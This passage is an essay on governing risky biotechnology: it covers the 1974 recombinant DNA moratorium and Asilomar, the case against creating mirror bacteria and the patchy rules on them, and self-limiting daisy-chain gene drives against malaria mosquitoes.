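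In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume. They matched the precautions to each experiment's likely danger. Low-risk work needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier work required sealed cabinets, special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the American government turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and it began relaxing them within a few years as evidence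 of safety accumulated.

Several things made the pause easier to keep. It was short and covered only a few types of experiment. The people who had to comply were mostly academics who depended on public grants and one another's good opinion, and they knew a meeting would soon decide how they could resume. But the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme that would use the same methods.

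Some scientists thought the whole exercise was a mistake. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon argued that the danger was imaginary and the rules would only slow research. The rules did cause some delay. In 1977 a team in California copied the rat gene for insulin using a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet certified, and had to destroy the results and start again. Genentech used synthetic genes, which the rules did not cover, and announced in 1978 that it had made human insulin in bacteria.

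The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that biologists were setting rules for themselves when the whole world would bear the risk, and he warned in 1976 that "you cannot recall a new form of life". Nobody has since traced a serious accident to recombinant DNA research. That is consistent with Watson's view that there was little to fear, but careful laboratories and weakened bacteria would also explain it.

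### Mirror life

Chargaff's warning applies much more clearly to *mirror life*, which does not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, and explained why in a 299-page technical report. Several had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their research. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* sets out their argument. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack a mirror bacterium. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise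 it, and most antibiotics would probably have little effect. Chemists could make mirror-image antibiotics, but these would work poorly without help from the immune system. A mirror bacterium that escaped could therefore spread widely and kill many species.

A mirror organism would also be at a disadvantage, because it could use fewer nutrients. British scientific advisers have noted that its reversed structure might help it evade immunity but might also hinder some ways of infecting ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Nobody can settle the question by experiment without making the organism, so the warning is inferred from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria.

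A stop policy would be almost useless against mirror bacteria, because if one escaped and spread, it would keep multiplying even if the laboratory closed. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) concludes that watching the technology and managing its harms as they appear would not work, and that prevention is the only reliable defence. A speed limit would not help much either, because there would be few reliable warning signs before the first organism existed (Homeland Security Newswire, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of RAND's plan). In Guerreiro and colleagues' terms, this is the irreversible case, where the only choice is whether to permit or forbid the technology at the start.

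The scientists estimated in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Research on its possible components has continued. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported assembling a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. The cell could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but the same skills would help in making one.

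Official restrictions are still patchy. In March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks of mirror organisms "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. A US policy dated 20 July prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the policy mentions the creation of mirror organisms only in a footnote. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. But a private company that takes no federal money has much less to lose, and no binding ban covers the whole world.

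RAND wants the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers on prevention, because a mirror organism would threaten every country, no matter who made it. This shared threat makes agreement more likely than it was for nuclear weapons, since no country would gain from being the only one with a mirror bacterium. But RAND expects that some people might reject the warnings, or believe that they could control the organism and use it as a weapon.

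A ban that covered only mirror organisms would sacrifice little, since creating them has hardly any real benefit beyond the scientific achievement, according to The Straits Times. Mirror-image molecules are more valuable because the body breaks them down slowly, so they can make longer-lasting drugs. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one. A mirror bacterium might have made such molecules cheaply, but chemists can already make many of them without one.

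Scientists disagree about how early in the research a prohibition should begin. If governments prohibit only the final step, a laboratory could assemble everything needed for a mirror cell and leave that step to somebody less careful. If they prohibit the earlier steps too, they will stop useful medical research. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to monitor. The Straits Times suggests increasing scrutiny as researchers combine more of the necessary abilities. This seems sensible as long as the prohibition begins before anyone makes the first living mirror cell, although it requires regulators to know what private laboratories are doing.

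### Gene drives that die out

Some organisms may be worth releasing if they are designed to disappear. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half its offspring. A *gene drive* is a genetic element that nearly all offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Scientists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year.

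Suppose scientists release enough mosquitoes for a new gene to make up one in every thousand copies in the population. The table compares a perfect gene drive that does its carriers no harm with an ordinary gene that leaves its carriers with a fifth fewer offspring.

| Generations after release | Perfect drive | Ordinary gene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 64% | 0.01% |
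| 12 | 98% | 0.007% |

Mosquitoes can produce a new generation in a few weeks, so a gene drive could take over a population within about a year. By the time anyone noticed a problem, it might have reached several countries, and the ordinary gene would be nearly gone.

A *daisy-chain drive* is a compromise that splits a gene drive into several parts, such as A, B and C. C helps B to spread, and B helps A, which carries the useful change. Nothing helps C, so it gradually disappears. B then stops spreading and disappears too, followed by A. The chain can change a local population for a while but should run out before it spreads around the world. This design mainly reduces persistence, so the damage would fade even if nobody could catch the mosquitoes.

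A self-limiting drive gives up some of the benefit, because scientists would have to release more mosquitoes and keep releasing them, which would be expensive in remote areas where malaria is worst. A self-sustaining drive might protect those areas after one small release. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped propose gene drives based on modern gene editing, later warned against using self-sustaining ones for ordinary conservation because they would probably spread far beyond their target. He has been more open to using them against malaria, where so many people would die during a delay.

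The design could fail if parts of the chain combined by accident and gave C a way to spread, because the drive might then sustain itself. Only experiments can show how likely this is, and it would be sensible to begin them in cages.

In August 2025 the research group Target Malaria released genetically modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive in a village in Burkina Faso. Eleven days later the government ordered the project to stop. The scientists could not recall the mosquitoes, but without a drive the modification should die out by itself.
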